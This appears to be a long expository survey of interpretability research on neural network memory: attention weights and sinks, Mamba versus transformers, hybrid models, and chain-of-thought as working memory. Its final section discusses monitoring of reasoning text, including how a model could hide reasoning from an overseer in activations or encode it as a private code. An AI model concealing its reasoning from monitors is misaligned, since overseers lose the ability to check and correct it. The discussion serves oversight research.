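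Even a tiny hidden state can be hard to explain completely. *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes a recurrent network with 16 hidden units and 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers and reports the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out approximately what five of the units do. One stores the largest number before the latest input, and another stores how much the latest input exceeds that number. After the inputs 3, 1 and 5, these units hold about 3 and 2. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC could not explain them in the same way.

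Under ARC's demanding standard, an explanation should let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing the network on random examples. ARC could do this for a network with 10 parameters and roughly for one with 32, but not for the one with 432. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million, and the researchers who studied it do not attempt such an estimate. The program that Graves and colleagues inferred for copying would not meet the standard either, since it implies that the network makes no mistakes until it runs out of slots.

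## Attention weights: does a large read weight show what was used?

Attention, the core mechanism of today's language models, stores a vector for each position in a text and reads these vectors with the same equation as a Neural Turing Machine. Researchers have argued for years about whether the read weights, called attention weights, explain a network's answers. Their experiments therefore also test whether an external memory's read weights faithfully show what the network used.

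A small calculation shows how a weight can mislead. Suppose a read puts a weight of 0.9 on a slot that contains (0.01, 0) and 0.1 on a slot that contains (0, 1):

$$0.9\,(0.01, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 1) = (0.009,\ 0.1)$$

The first slot gets nine times the weight of the second, but the second contributes about eleven times as much to the read vector, so a plot of the weights would highlight the slot that contributes less.

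### Weight, length and direction

This happens in real networks. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied BERT, an early language model with 144 attention heads, each of which has its own weights. A head first transforms every stored vector $x_j$ into $f(x_j)$ and then adds up the results:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

Most analyses looked only at the weight $\alpha_{ij}$. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the whole term $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ instead, using 992 passages from Wikipedia.

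Many of BERT's attention heads give a very large weight to the separator token that follows each paragraph of input, yet earlier work found that changing this weight hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the more weight a separator received, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. Ordinary words showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words through shorter vectors rather than smaller weights. The rarer a word was, the longer its transformed vector tended to be (a correlation of 0.75), while its weight was almost unrelated to its rarity (0.06).

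The researchers also trained networks to translate German into English and used the attention to match words between the two languages. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, compared with 25.0% for choosing the one with the longest weighted vector. But human annotators supplied the correct matches, so this tests whether the record is plausible more than whether it is faithful.

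Length is not enough either, because two long vectors can cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore add a third factor, direction:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

Here $\tilde{v}_j$ is the transformed vector and $o_i$ is the output. The contributions to an output sum to 1, and a vector that points against the output has a negative contribution. In the two-slot example, the slot with 90% of the weight has a contribution of 0.008.

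In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the weight alone explained only 5.5% of the variation in contributions. With the first token left out, the weight explained 44.9%, and weight and direction together explained 83.4%. To test whether contributions matter to the model's predictions, Cunningham and Muça Cirone also deleted tokens' values and measured the effect on perplexity. In all four language models they tested, contributions were best at identifying the important and unimportant tokens, followed by weights adjusted only for length and then raw weights.

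### Attention sinks

The first token needs separate treatment because it is usually an attention sink, a token that receives a large weight whatever it contains. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a sink's essential property as the mismatch between its large weight and its small contribution.

Sinks make sense because the weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to read. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains why putting it on a sink is harmless. The output of a read can't be longer than the weighted sum of the stored vectors' lengths. If 95% of the weight falls on a vector of length 0.01 and the rest on vectors of length 1, the output's length is at most 0.06. The layer adds this output to the token's existing vector, which barely changes. The large weight does affect the computation, but it indicates that the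 head read almost nothing.

Sinks also contain little information about the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama 2 7B, a rescaling step before attention makes the vectors of different sink tokens almost identical.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, 2026) tested what happens when sinks disappear in ten models that answer questions about images. The questions were about small objects whose positions the researchers knew. They counted a piece of the image as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and got at least 100 times the weight that an equal split would give it. A transformer stores two vectors for each token in a key-value cache. The key determines how much weight the token attracts, and the value determines what a read returns.

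Four of the models had strong sinks and could attend to the whole input in every layer. In the layer where the sinks were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the weight on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Zhang and colleagues then edited the sinks' keys so that they no longer attracted this weight. Most of the weight moved to a sink in the text, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The piece of the image with the most weight was never on the right object before the edit, but it was in 16% to 72% of images afterwards.

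This matters for tools that rely on the weights, such as one that zooms in on the part of the image with the most weight. For one of the models, this tool missed the object 78% of the time with the original weights and 10% of the time with the edited ones.

The three Gemma-4 models were an exception. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question's tokens can't attend to the sink in the text, and image tokens act as sinks instead. The value vectors of these sinks are of ordinary length and dominate the attention output in those layers. Removing these sinks changed predictions much more than removing sinks did in the other models. The attention weights alone would not have shown this difference. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes sinks with short value vectors, which have little influence,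 from sinks with long ones, which can dominate the output.

Even a short vector can matter, though. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value in Llama tends to point away from those of other tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as they gradually shrank this value to zero. They suggest that it normally cancels out the small contributions that add up when a head gives a little weight to many irrelevant tokens. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding, because their edit removed only the image sinks and left the text sink.

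*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the sink causes most of the mismatch between weights and contents, but that the tokens with the largest weights remain an imperfect guide even when the sink is ignored.

### Reading from recurrent states

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output began with an older design, in which an attention layer reads the hidden states an LSTM produced at every word. This design is closer to an external memory with an LSTM controller.

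In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights in such networks indicate which words led to an answer. They used an LSTM that reads text in both directions, so each stored state can contain information about any word. The tasks included classifying reviews and medical records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient, which measures how much the answer changes when the word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. The other is how much the answer changes when the word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order.

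They repeated the comparison with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, so each stored vector contains information only about its own word. The table gives the average correlation between weights and gradients.

| Task | LSTM encoder | Separate words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews from IMDb, predicted negative | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey, predicted baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 |
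| Acute or chronic anemia, predicted acute | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles from CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |

Attention weights also correlated more strongly with the effect of leaving a word out in the simple encoder, by about 0.375 on average. Some of this advantage comes from the architecture. In the simple encoder, a word can affect the answer only through its own stored vector, so its attention weight is a factor in its gradient. In an LSTM, a word can also affect the answer through every other stored state, which its own weight doesn't measure. The simple encoder was about as accurate as the LSTM at classification but much worse at answering questions.

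Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither measure of importance is the ground truth, and that the ranking of many unimportant words may add noise. The concern about noise seems justified. In a similar LSTM network, Mohankumar and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.80 between attention weights and gradients on IMDb, and Pearson correlation depends less on how the unimportant words are ranked. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because by Kendall's τ the gradients generally agreed with the effects of leaving words out much better than the attention weights did.

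In other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the weights but left the stored states alone. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and found many cases where the answer hardly changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They often found some that barely overlapped with the originals. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", but the prediction was the same.

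One exception was when the network predicted that a patient had diabetes. Changing the weights then usually did change the answer. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in a medical record are decisive, and the rest of the record doesn't contain the same evidence.

### Deleting what the network read

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a lower standard, asking only whether attention weights show which stored vectors matter, regardless of which words those vectors describe. Their networks sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes.

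The simplest test was to set the largest weight to zero, rescale the others to sum to 1, and check whether the network chose a different class. The test was then repeated with a randomly chosen weight. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither deletion changed the class for networks with recurrent encoders that read whole sentences. This was surprising, because these networks typically had ten or fewer sentences to read. But a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to identify the class, so the result doesn't prove that the weights were wrong.

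A second test dealt with this by deleting vectors one at a time until the class changed. If the weights show which vectors matter, deleting those with the largest weights first should change the class after few deletions. This order usually needed fewer deletions than a random one. However, the researchers also ordered the vectors by gradient, which here measures how much the decision responds to each attention weight. In every network with an encoder, the cases where the gradient order needed fewer deletions than the weight order were at least 1.6 times as common as the cases where it needed more.

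The reason is probably the same as for sinks. These networks use a linear classifier after the read, so the gradient for a weight depends on how strongly the vector it multiplies pushes the network toward its decision. A ranking based only on the slots' contents did better than one based only on the sizes of the weights.

Serrano and Smith also varied how much the encoder mixes words. Their convolutional encoder combined each word with only two neighbors on either side. When attention covered individual words, networks with this encoder changed their decisions after far fewer deletions than networks with recurrent encoders. Networks without any encoder needed fewer still, and their attention weights were roughly as good a guide as gradients, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's comparison. Removing the recurrent encoder reduced accuracy by three to six percentage points, depending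 on the dataset.

### What counts as an alternative explanation

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's findings about correlations but objected on two grounds to the search for alternative weights.

One objection is that no network produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. A trained network's attention layer computes its weights from the stored states, and the layer and the states develop together during training. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and chose new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a proper adversary is a complete trained network that gives nearly the same answers as the original on all texts but whose attention layer produces different weights.

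Their other objection is that an explanation need not be the only possible one. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the network combines them into a single score. Because there are so many weights to adjust, different combinations can give the same score.

They then ran four tests, only on tasks with two classes. First, they forced the attention weights to be equal. On two collections of news texts, the F1 score hardly changed (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so the learned weights contributed little to performance and could explain little. On the diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next, they trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much this alone changed the weights. On short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights were quite stable. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot, so it is less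 impressive that Jain and Wallace could find different weights there.

In the third test, they trained adversaries of the kind they had called for, rewarding a network for matching the original's predictions and for moving its attention weights away from the original's. On all four remaining datasets, this produced adversaries that were about as accurate as the original but had substantially different weights. For the same change in predictions, these adversaries' weights differed less from the original's than the weights found by Jain and Wallace's separate searches. The result still confirms that a network's predictions don't determine its attention weights.

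In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights are useful to another network. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and combined its results using weights from various sources. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
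| Original LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked best or almost best on every dataset. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures real information about which words matter.

This is good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. The LSTM reads the whole text before the attention layer sets the weights, so the weights could encode the LSTM's prediction. They might emphasize "brilliant", for example, because the LSTM has already classified the review as positive. The adversaries in this test also differed more from the original weights than the adversaries that best matched the original model's accuracy, so less extreme alternatives might have been better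 guides.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that anyone looking for the one true link between a network's inputs and outputs should be cautious about attention, but they defend its use as a plausible account. For a memory trace, faithfulness matters more than plausibility, because the purpose of logging reads is to find out what the network actually did.

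*Order in the Court* (2021) lists later attempts to improve the weights by making them sparser, guiding them during training, or adjusting for the length of the stored vectors. It also mentions the more basic objection that there is little reason to worry about whether attention is faithful when other methods measure the importance of inputs directly.

### When every slot holds nearly the same thing

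Mohankumar and colleagues found that stored LSTM states are similar to each other, which also explains why shuffling the weights often changes so little. If two slots contain (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a read vector of (1, 0.08), and swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08), which is almost the same. If the slots contain (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the swap changes the read vector from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

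To measure similarity, the researchers compared each stored state $h_i$ with the average state $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(h_i, \bar{h})$$

A conicity near 1 means that all $m$ states point in nearly the same direction. Across 14 datasets, LSTM states had a conicity between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

They tried two ways of making the states more distinct. One removes the part of each new state that points in the same direction as the average of the earlier states. The other adds conicity to the training loss, which reduced conicity by 71% to 93%. Accuracy usually changed little with this penalty, although it fell from 63.1% to 58.2% on questions about CNN articles.

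The weights then became more informative in several ways. Shuffling them changed the output much more, and on several datasets, deleting states in order of weight changed the decision sooner. The correlation between weights and gradients also increased on most datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | LSTM with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.56 | 0.91 |
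| bAbI, two facts | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The first finding is almost guaranteed, since reweighting distinct vectors changes their sum. The gradients are better evidence because they measure the influence of the original words. If the states had become distinct without becoming more closely tied to their own words, there would have been no obvious reason for this correlation to rise.

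The results also suggest that a network can use context and still have informative weights. On the bAbI questions that need one fact, the LSTM with the penalty was right every time, while a network that processed words separately was right only 42% of the time. The LSTM's states must therefore have combined information from several words, yet its weights agreed closely with the gradients.

Fifteen computer science graduates judged the penalized LSTM's weights the better explanation for 72% of the Yelp reviews and 99% of the bAbI questions. But these judgments measure how convincing the weights look. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested how much attention-based explanations improve people's understanding of a model, and concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation.

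### When a read weighting is good evidence

Even when the memory's contents are distinct and substantial, a large read weight doesn't show what was used if the same information can reach the output in another way. In a transformer, each layer adds the result of attention to the vector the token already had, so that vector bypasses the read. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues included this route in their analysis and found that attention between tokens affected the vectors less than researchers had assumed. In a network that reads from LSTM states, several slots may hold the same evidence, so the other route can run through the memory itself.

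Together, the studies suggest that a read weighting shows what a network used only if each slot holds distinct content, the slot vectors aren't too short, and no other route carries the same information. A vector's direction matters too, since even a long vector has little effect if the rest of the network doesn't respond to that direction. None of the studies tests all these requirements in one network.

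In a Neural Turing Machine that copies random vectors with a feedforward controller, a large read weight comes close to showing what was used, because the slots hold unrelated vectors and the controller can't keep a second copy of the sequence. Read weights are much weaker evidence in the simplified DNC used for memory tracking, because an LSTM fills its slots and can also send information straight to the output. Logging the length of each weighted vector and the similarity between slots would expose some misleading weights, but it couldn't replace an intervention.

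## Transformers and Mamba: stored entries compared with a compressed state

Large language models are now built with either kind of memory. A transformer stores an entry for every token it has read, while Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, compresses what it has read into a state of fixed size. Researchers can compare the two kinds in models of similar size trained on the same text, and hybrid models contain both.

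### How each memory changes

At each token, an attention layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It appends the key and value to its key-value cache and then reads the whole cache:

$$K_t = [K_{t-1};\ k_t], \qquad V_t = [V_{t-1};\ v_t], \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j$$

The query and the keys determine the attention weights $\alpha_{tj}$. A transformer adds one entry per token, whereas a Neural Turing Machine rewrites a fixed set of slots. Later writes don't change a transformer's existing entries, so each entry holds the result of a single write.

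A transformer also has no recurrent hidden state. Everything it keeps from earlier tokens is in the cache, so it resembles a Neural Turing Machine with a feedforward controller, the case the 2014 claim is about.

However, a transformer writes a new entry for each token at every layer. In the first layer, the entry for "garden" depends only on that token and its position. The layer's attention then adds information from earlier tokens, and the second layer computes its key and value from the result. Ten layers up, the entry labeled "garden" may contain information from much of the preceding sentence. La Rosa found the same dispersion of inputs with an LSTM controller, though it was caused by the hidden state rather than by reads, as it is in the transformer.

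A Mamba layer consists of many channels, each with a small state $h_t$ of its own:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

$A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ how strongly the new input enters, and $C_t$ how the layer reads the state. Mamba computes all three from the current input. As *LongMamba* (2025) explains, the decay factors in $A_t$ are always below 1, so old contents keep fading. There are no slots, and each step changes the whole state. In the terms of the 2014 claim, Mamba's state is a hidden state. But Mamba's gates, unlike an LSTM's, don't depend on the layer's previous state, so the state is a weighted sum of past inputs.

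Some newer recurrent layers are closer to the 2014 design than a transformer is. Gated DeltaNet, which the Qwen3.5 language models use, stores a matrix:

$$S_t = g_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

The factor in brackets removes part of what the matrix stores under the current key, and the last term adds a new value under that key. The update is an erase followed by an add, addressed by a key instead of a slot number.

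### Mamba's state as weights over past inputs

Suppose a channel's state is a single number, its inputs are 4, 2 and 1, and $B_t$ and $C_t$ are always 1. If the decay factor is 0.9 at the second step and 0.5 at the third, the state goes from 4 to 5.6 to 3.8. The final state is a weighted sum of the inputs, 0.45 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived these weights in general. The weight of input $j$ in the output at step $t$ is

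$$\tilde{\alpha}_{t,j} = C_t \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} A_k\right) B_j$$

This is exact, and it gives Mamba something like the read log of an external memory. The log requires recording the inputs and gates as the model runs, because countless histories could produce the same state of 3.8. Recording them is easy, so the lack of slots is less of an obstacle than it seems.

But the log is much larger than a transformer's. A small Mamba image classifier has 384 channels per layer where a comparable transformer has three attention heads, and each number in a channel's state has its own table of weights. Ali and colleagues estimate the difference at three orders of magnitude. They average the tables over channels to get a readable map, but the weights can be negative, so contributions may cancel.

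Ali and colleagues tested such maps on image classifiers by blacking out patches of the image. When they removed the highest-weighted patches first, Mamba's accuracy fell further than the transformer's (to an average of 17.3%, against 20.7%), which suggests that Mamba's map is better. But its accuracy also fell further when they removed the lowest-weighted patches first (to 34.0%, against 40.8%), which suggests the opposite. Mamba may just be more sensitive to black patches. They warn that these scores are not meant to show which model is more explainable.

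The weights also can't be used to reliably block information from passing between two tokens, which is simple in a transformer. To test whether token 12 gets something important from token 5, researchers can set that one attention weight to zero. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tried the equivalent in the language model Mamba-2.8b by subtracting the earlier token's weighted contribution, but the model could often still use information from that token.

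The cause is a short convolution before the state update, which mixes each token with the three before it. Token 5 therefore also enters the state through positions 6, 7 and 8, and a nonlinear function after the convolution makes it hard to calculate how much to subtract to remove the token's effect. The weights are exact, but they apply to these mixed inputs rather than to individual tokens. Sharma and colleagues had to hide a token from all later tokens at once, which is a much less precise test.

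### Which tools transferred

Other methods transferred more easily. Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer, on facts such as which sport Michael Jordan played. They replaced his name with Pelé's, then restored the original activations at one layer and token at a time to see where this brought back "basketball". In both models, restoring activations had the most effect at the last token of the name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers.

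They could also change a fact in Mamba by editing a single weight matrix, and the change held up when they reworded the question. In another test, a simple linear function could replace Mamba's own computation for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 categories, compared with 11 for Pythia. In transformers, the feedforward blocks act mainly at the last token of the name, but no component of Mamba specializes in this way.

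Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three more methods on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations, changed the probability of a chosen behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a similar transformer. Reading a provisional prediction from each layer worked in both kinds of model. The third method used probes to recover the right answer from models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a standard probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. A detector for the unusual "Bob" cases scored 0.79 on Mamba and 0.84 on the transformer.

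These results are weaker evidence about the 2014 claim than they seem. Sharma and colleagues mostly studied facts stored in the weights during training, not information picked up from the current text. Paulo and colleagues probed the vector that passes from layer to layer, which transformers also have. In one experiment, they did change the recurrent state. They took the difference between the states after "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to RWKV's state once, just before the answer. The model then wrote its story about a dog in French.

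Models that behave similarly can also use different mechanisms. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for function vectors, which are activations that represent a task the model has inferred from examples. They found these vectors mainly in attention layers and Mamba layers, but suspect that Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, works differently.

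### How the models recall what they have read

Associative recall tests working memory more directly. After reading "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", a model should answer 3. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of several designs on lists of 32 pairs. They then corrupted the relevant key (here, the first C) and restored the original activations at a single position between the first and second layers. If restoring the activations at the value 3 brings back the correct answer, the model has already linked the key to the value. The table shows the probability (%) of the correct answer for the largest models.

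| Design | Normal | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

With attention, an investigator can find an intermediate step at a specific token, where the entry for 3 also records that its key is C. In Mamba, no such step is visible between layers, because a single layer both links the pair and retrieves the value. The type of memory doesn't fully explain this difference. Based combines short convolutions with a recurrent form of attention that has a fixed-size state, yet it behaved just like the transformer.

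Arora and colleagues found that the short convolution in Mamba's layers links each key to its value. When they cut its width from two tokens to one, Mamba could no longer learn the task. The convolution moved the key to the value's position in only one of the trained models, so a map of weights over tokens could easily highlight a neighboring token instead.

Transformers and Mamba models look more alike when they are large and trained on ordinary text. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied how a transformer, two Mamba-based models and a hybrid pick the right letter on multiple-choice questions. All of them used one set of heads to gather each option into a single position and another set to combine the results. In a pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B, disabling either of two heads reduced accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level expected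 from guessing. Mamba's heads shift less sharply between tokens, so it needs more of them. Bick and colleagues think Arora and colleagues saw a bigger difference because they used shallow models and artificial tasks.

Llama gathers information about each option at the line break after it. A log of the decisive read would therefore show a line break, even though the information came from the words before it. A reader could still identify the right option from the log, much as memory tracking worked better for sentences than for words.

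### Hybrids, with both memories in one model

Hybrids allow the closest comparison because the same model reads the same text into both memories. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had hybrids read a passage, then deleted either the cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's scores in percent.

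| Memory kept | Value for a key | Item at a position | Requested language | Requested persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 100 | 97 | 69 |
| Cache only | 89 | 98 | 1 | 14 |
| Recurrent state only | 0 | 0 | 70 | 49 |

A model that had read "Answer only in French" could name French as the requested language when it had only the cache, but it replied "Hello!" to a greeting. When it had only the state, it replied "Bonjour!" The state seems to preserve themes better than individual words. After a list with words like "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only its state wrongly reported seeing a closely related word, such as "sleep", 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated words.

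Models never normally run with a memory deleted, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one passage with the state from another. Qwen3.5-4B always took the dictionary value from the cache's passage and the language from the state's passage. Falcon-H1-34B did both only about 71% of the time. In the two largest Falcon models, the cache also carried the persona slightly better than the state did.

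The researchers found that much public software silently ignores a restored recurrent state when the question is entered as several tokens at once. Anyone repeating the experiment with such software could wrongly conclude that the state is empty.

For these models, then, a log of cache reads can show where a retrieved word came from but not why the answer is in French. Even for retrieval, the log doesn't show what determined which entry the model read. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. One attention layer put 83% of its weight on the right pair. The researchers then replaced the state of the three recurrent layers just before it with the state from a prompt about a different key. The model gave the other key's value in 99% of cases, although its own question was unchanged, so the recurrent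 state had determined which pair the model read.

A hybrid is therefore more like a Neural Turing Machine with an LSTM controller, the case the 2014 claim leaves out. A simple deletion test could have missed this. When Zeng and colleagues removed the output of those three recurrent layers, the attention layer's weight on the right pair fell to 6%, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers compensated.

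Recurrent states can sometimes help with lookup too, although Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found that retrieval fell to 0% when they disabled attention in two families of hybrids, RecurrentGemma and Jamba. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied the recurrent layers after a hybrid's last attention layer. Their models read that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and had to say where the ball is. Replacing the memory of those last layers with memory from a story in which Alice is in the kitchen made "kitchen" more likely relative to "garden" in four of seven hybrids, by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H and less in the other three.

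This usually didn't change the model's first choice. In the two models where the researchers checked, the effect followed Alice's name more than her place in the list, so these layers were looking up a value by its key, as an external memory does. A model's design doesn't determine whether it does this, since one of the four models is a smaller version, pruned and retrained, of a model that showed no such effect.

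### Tracing an answer to its source

No study has measured whether people, or automatic methods, can trace answers more accurately through a cache than through a recurrent state. Barez and colleagues note that researchers developed most current interpretability methods on transformers, and that earlier work has not addressed how recurrent states store and update information. A method that works worse on Mamba may therefore just need adapting.

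Indexing entries by token seems to make a Transformer easier to interpret. An investigator can see which entry a layer read and block that one read, which Sharma and colleagues could not do cleanly in Mamba. Rewriting Mamba's state as weights over past inputs removes much of the Transformer's advantage within a layer, but it leaves far more weights to examine, and the inputs are harder to separate. Across layers, both designs mix information from different tokens, so neither the Transformer's reads nor Mamba's weights directly show which token the information came from.

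A token's label also does not reveal what the model stored at that token. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) tried to decode individual writes to a recurrent state by training a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of recurring patterns, on the state of Qwen3.5-0.8B. One pattern appeared at punctuation next to numerals in lists, and another in parts of newly introduced names.

To test the patterns, Young replaced a single write with the pattern that best matched it. This disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, and at 88.1% of positions in a small Mamba-2 model. Deletion is a fairly easy baseline to beat, but random patterns did worse than deletion, so the learned patterns capture something about what the model writes. However, when Young retrained the dictionary from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the individual patterns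 reappeared. On the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the replacements did no better than chance.

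## Memory written in words: chains of thought and agents' notes

Young had to train a dictionary of patterns to guess what a recurrent state contained. Language models also keep information in the text they write, which needs no decoding. Before answering a hard question, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that can run to thousands of words, which it reads as it works toward the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this text a form of working memory. They argue that transformers must use it for sufficiently difficult tasks, much as a Neural Turing Machine with a feedforward controller must use its slots.

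### Why long reasoning passes through text

A transformer computes each token with a fixed number of layers. A result from one layer can reach later tokens through the key-value cache, but only at higher layers. A result that reaches the top layer can influence the lower layers again only if the model writes it down as a token, which then passes through all the layers.

Suppose a model has three layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes ten steps that each need the result of the one before. Without writing anything, the model can't get past step 3, however long the prompt is. If it writes down the result of step 3, the next pass can do steps 4 to 6, and two more passes take it to step 10. With $L$ layers and $n$ tokens written before the answer, the longest possible chain of steps is

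$$L\,(n + 1)$$

so this problem requires at least three written tokens.

A transformer's reliance on text restricts it much less than a feedforward controller's reliance on external memory. The controller can carry information to the next step only through memory, while a transformer needs text only to carry information from its top layer back to its bottom layer. Its cache stores activations for every token at every layer, and later tokens can read them whether or not any word expresses them. A model could store a guess at the answer in the cache and then write three paragraphs that never mention it. Steps have to appear in the text only when the chain is longer than the layers can perform. Reading hardly limits a transformer either, because its many attention heads in every layer avoid the bottleneck that made sorting hard for feedforward controllers.

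The text also has far less capacity than the cache. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry at most 17 bits, while the cache gains thousands of numbers at the same step.

The limit on unwritten reasoning depends on the model, since a larger one has more layers and may do more in each. Some long calculations also have shortcuts. For example, a model could combine eight successive rearrangements of a set of objects in three layers, by combining them in pairs in the first, combining the four results in pairs in the second, and combining the last two in the third. We therefore can't infer how much a model has to write from the number of steps in a textbook solution.

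Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might reason in text. It may be unable to do the task otherwise, or it may only tend to reason that way, in which case training could remove the tendency. They also warn that even when a model has to reason in text, the text may contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the part an overseer would want to see stays in the activations.

### What words add

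The clearest advantage of text over slots is that it is easier to decode. Csordás and Schmidhuber could not interpret their network's stored vectors even with a complete log, but anyone can read "24% of 30% is 7.2%" without training a probe.

The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because a model could use words as a private code, just as it can use the numbers in a memory slot. For example, it might write "however" whenever it has to carry a 1. Korbak and colleagues consider this possible but think that current models mostly use words as people do, because they learned from human text. Reinforcement learning could weaken this habit because it typically rewards only the final answer, so it shapes the chain of thought much as it shapes activations, by whether they help produce that answer. Earlier research found that models trained this way can drift away from readable English.

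*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three failures. The text may lack the information needed to predict the model's behavior, it may contain that information in a form that others can't easily understand, or the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. The people in Levy and colleagues' study read ordinary English, but they could hardly tell which sentences had influenced later ones.

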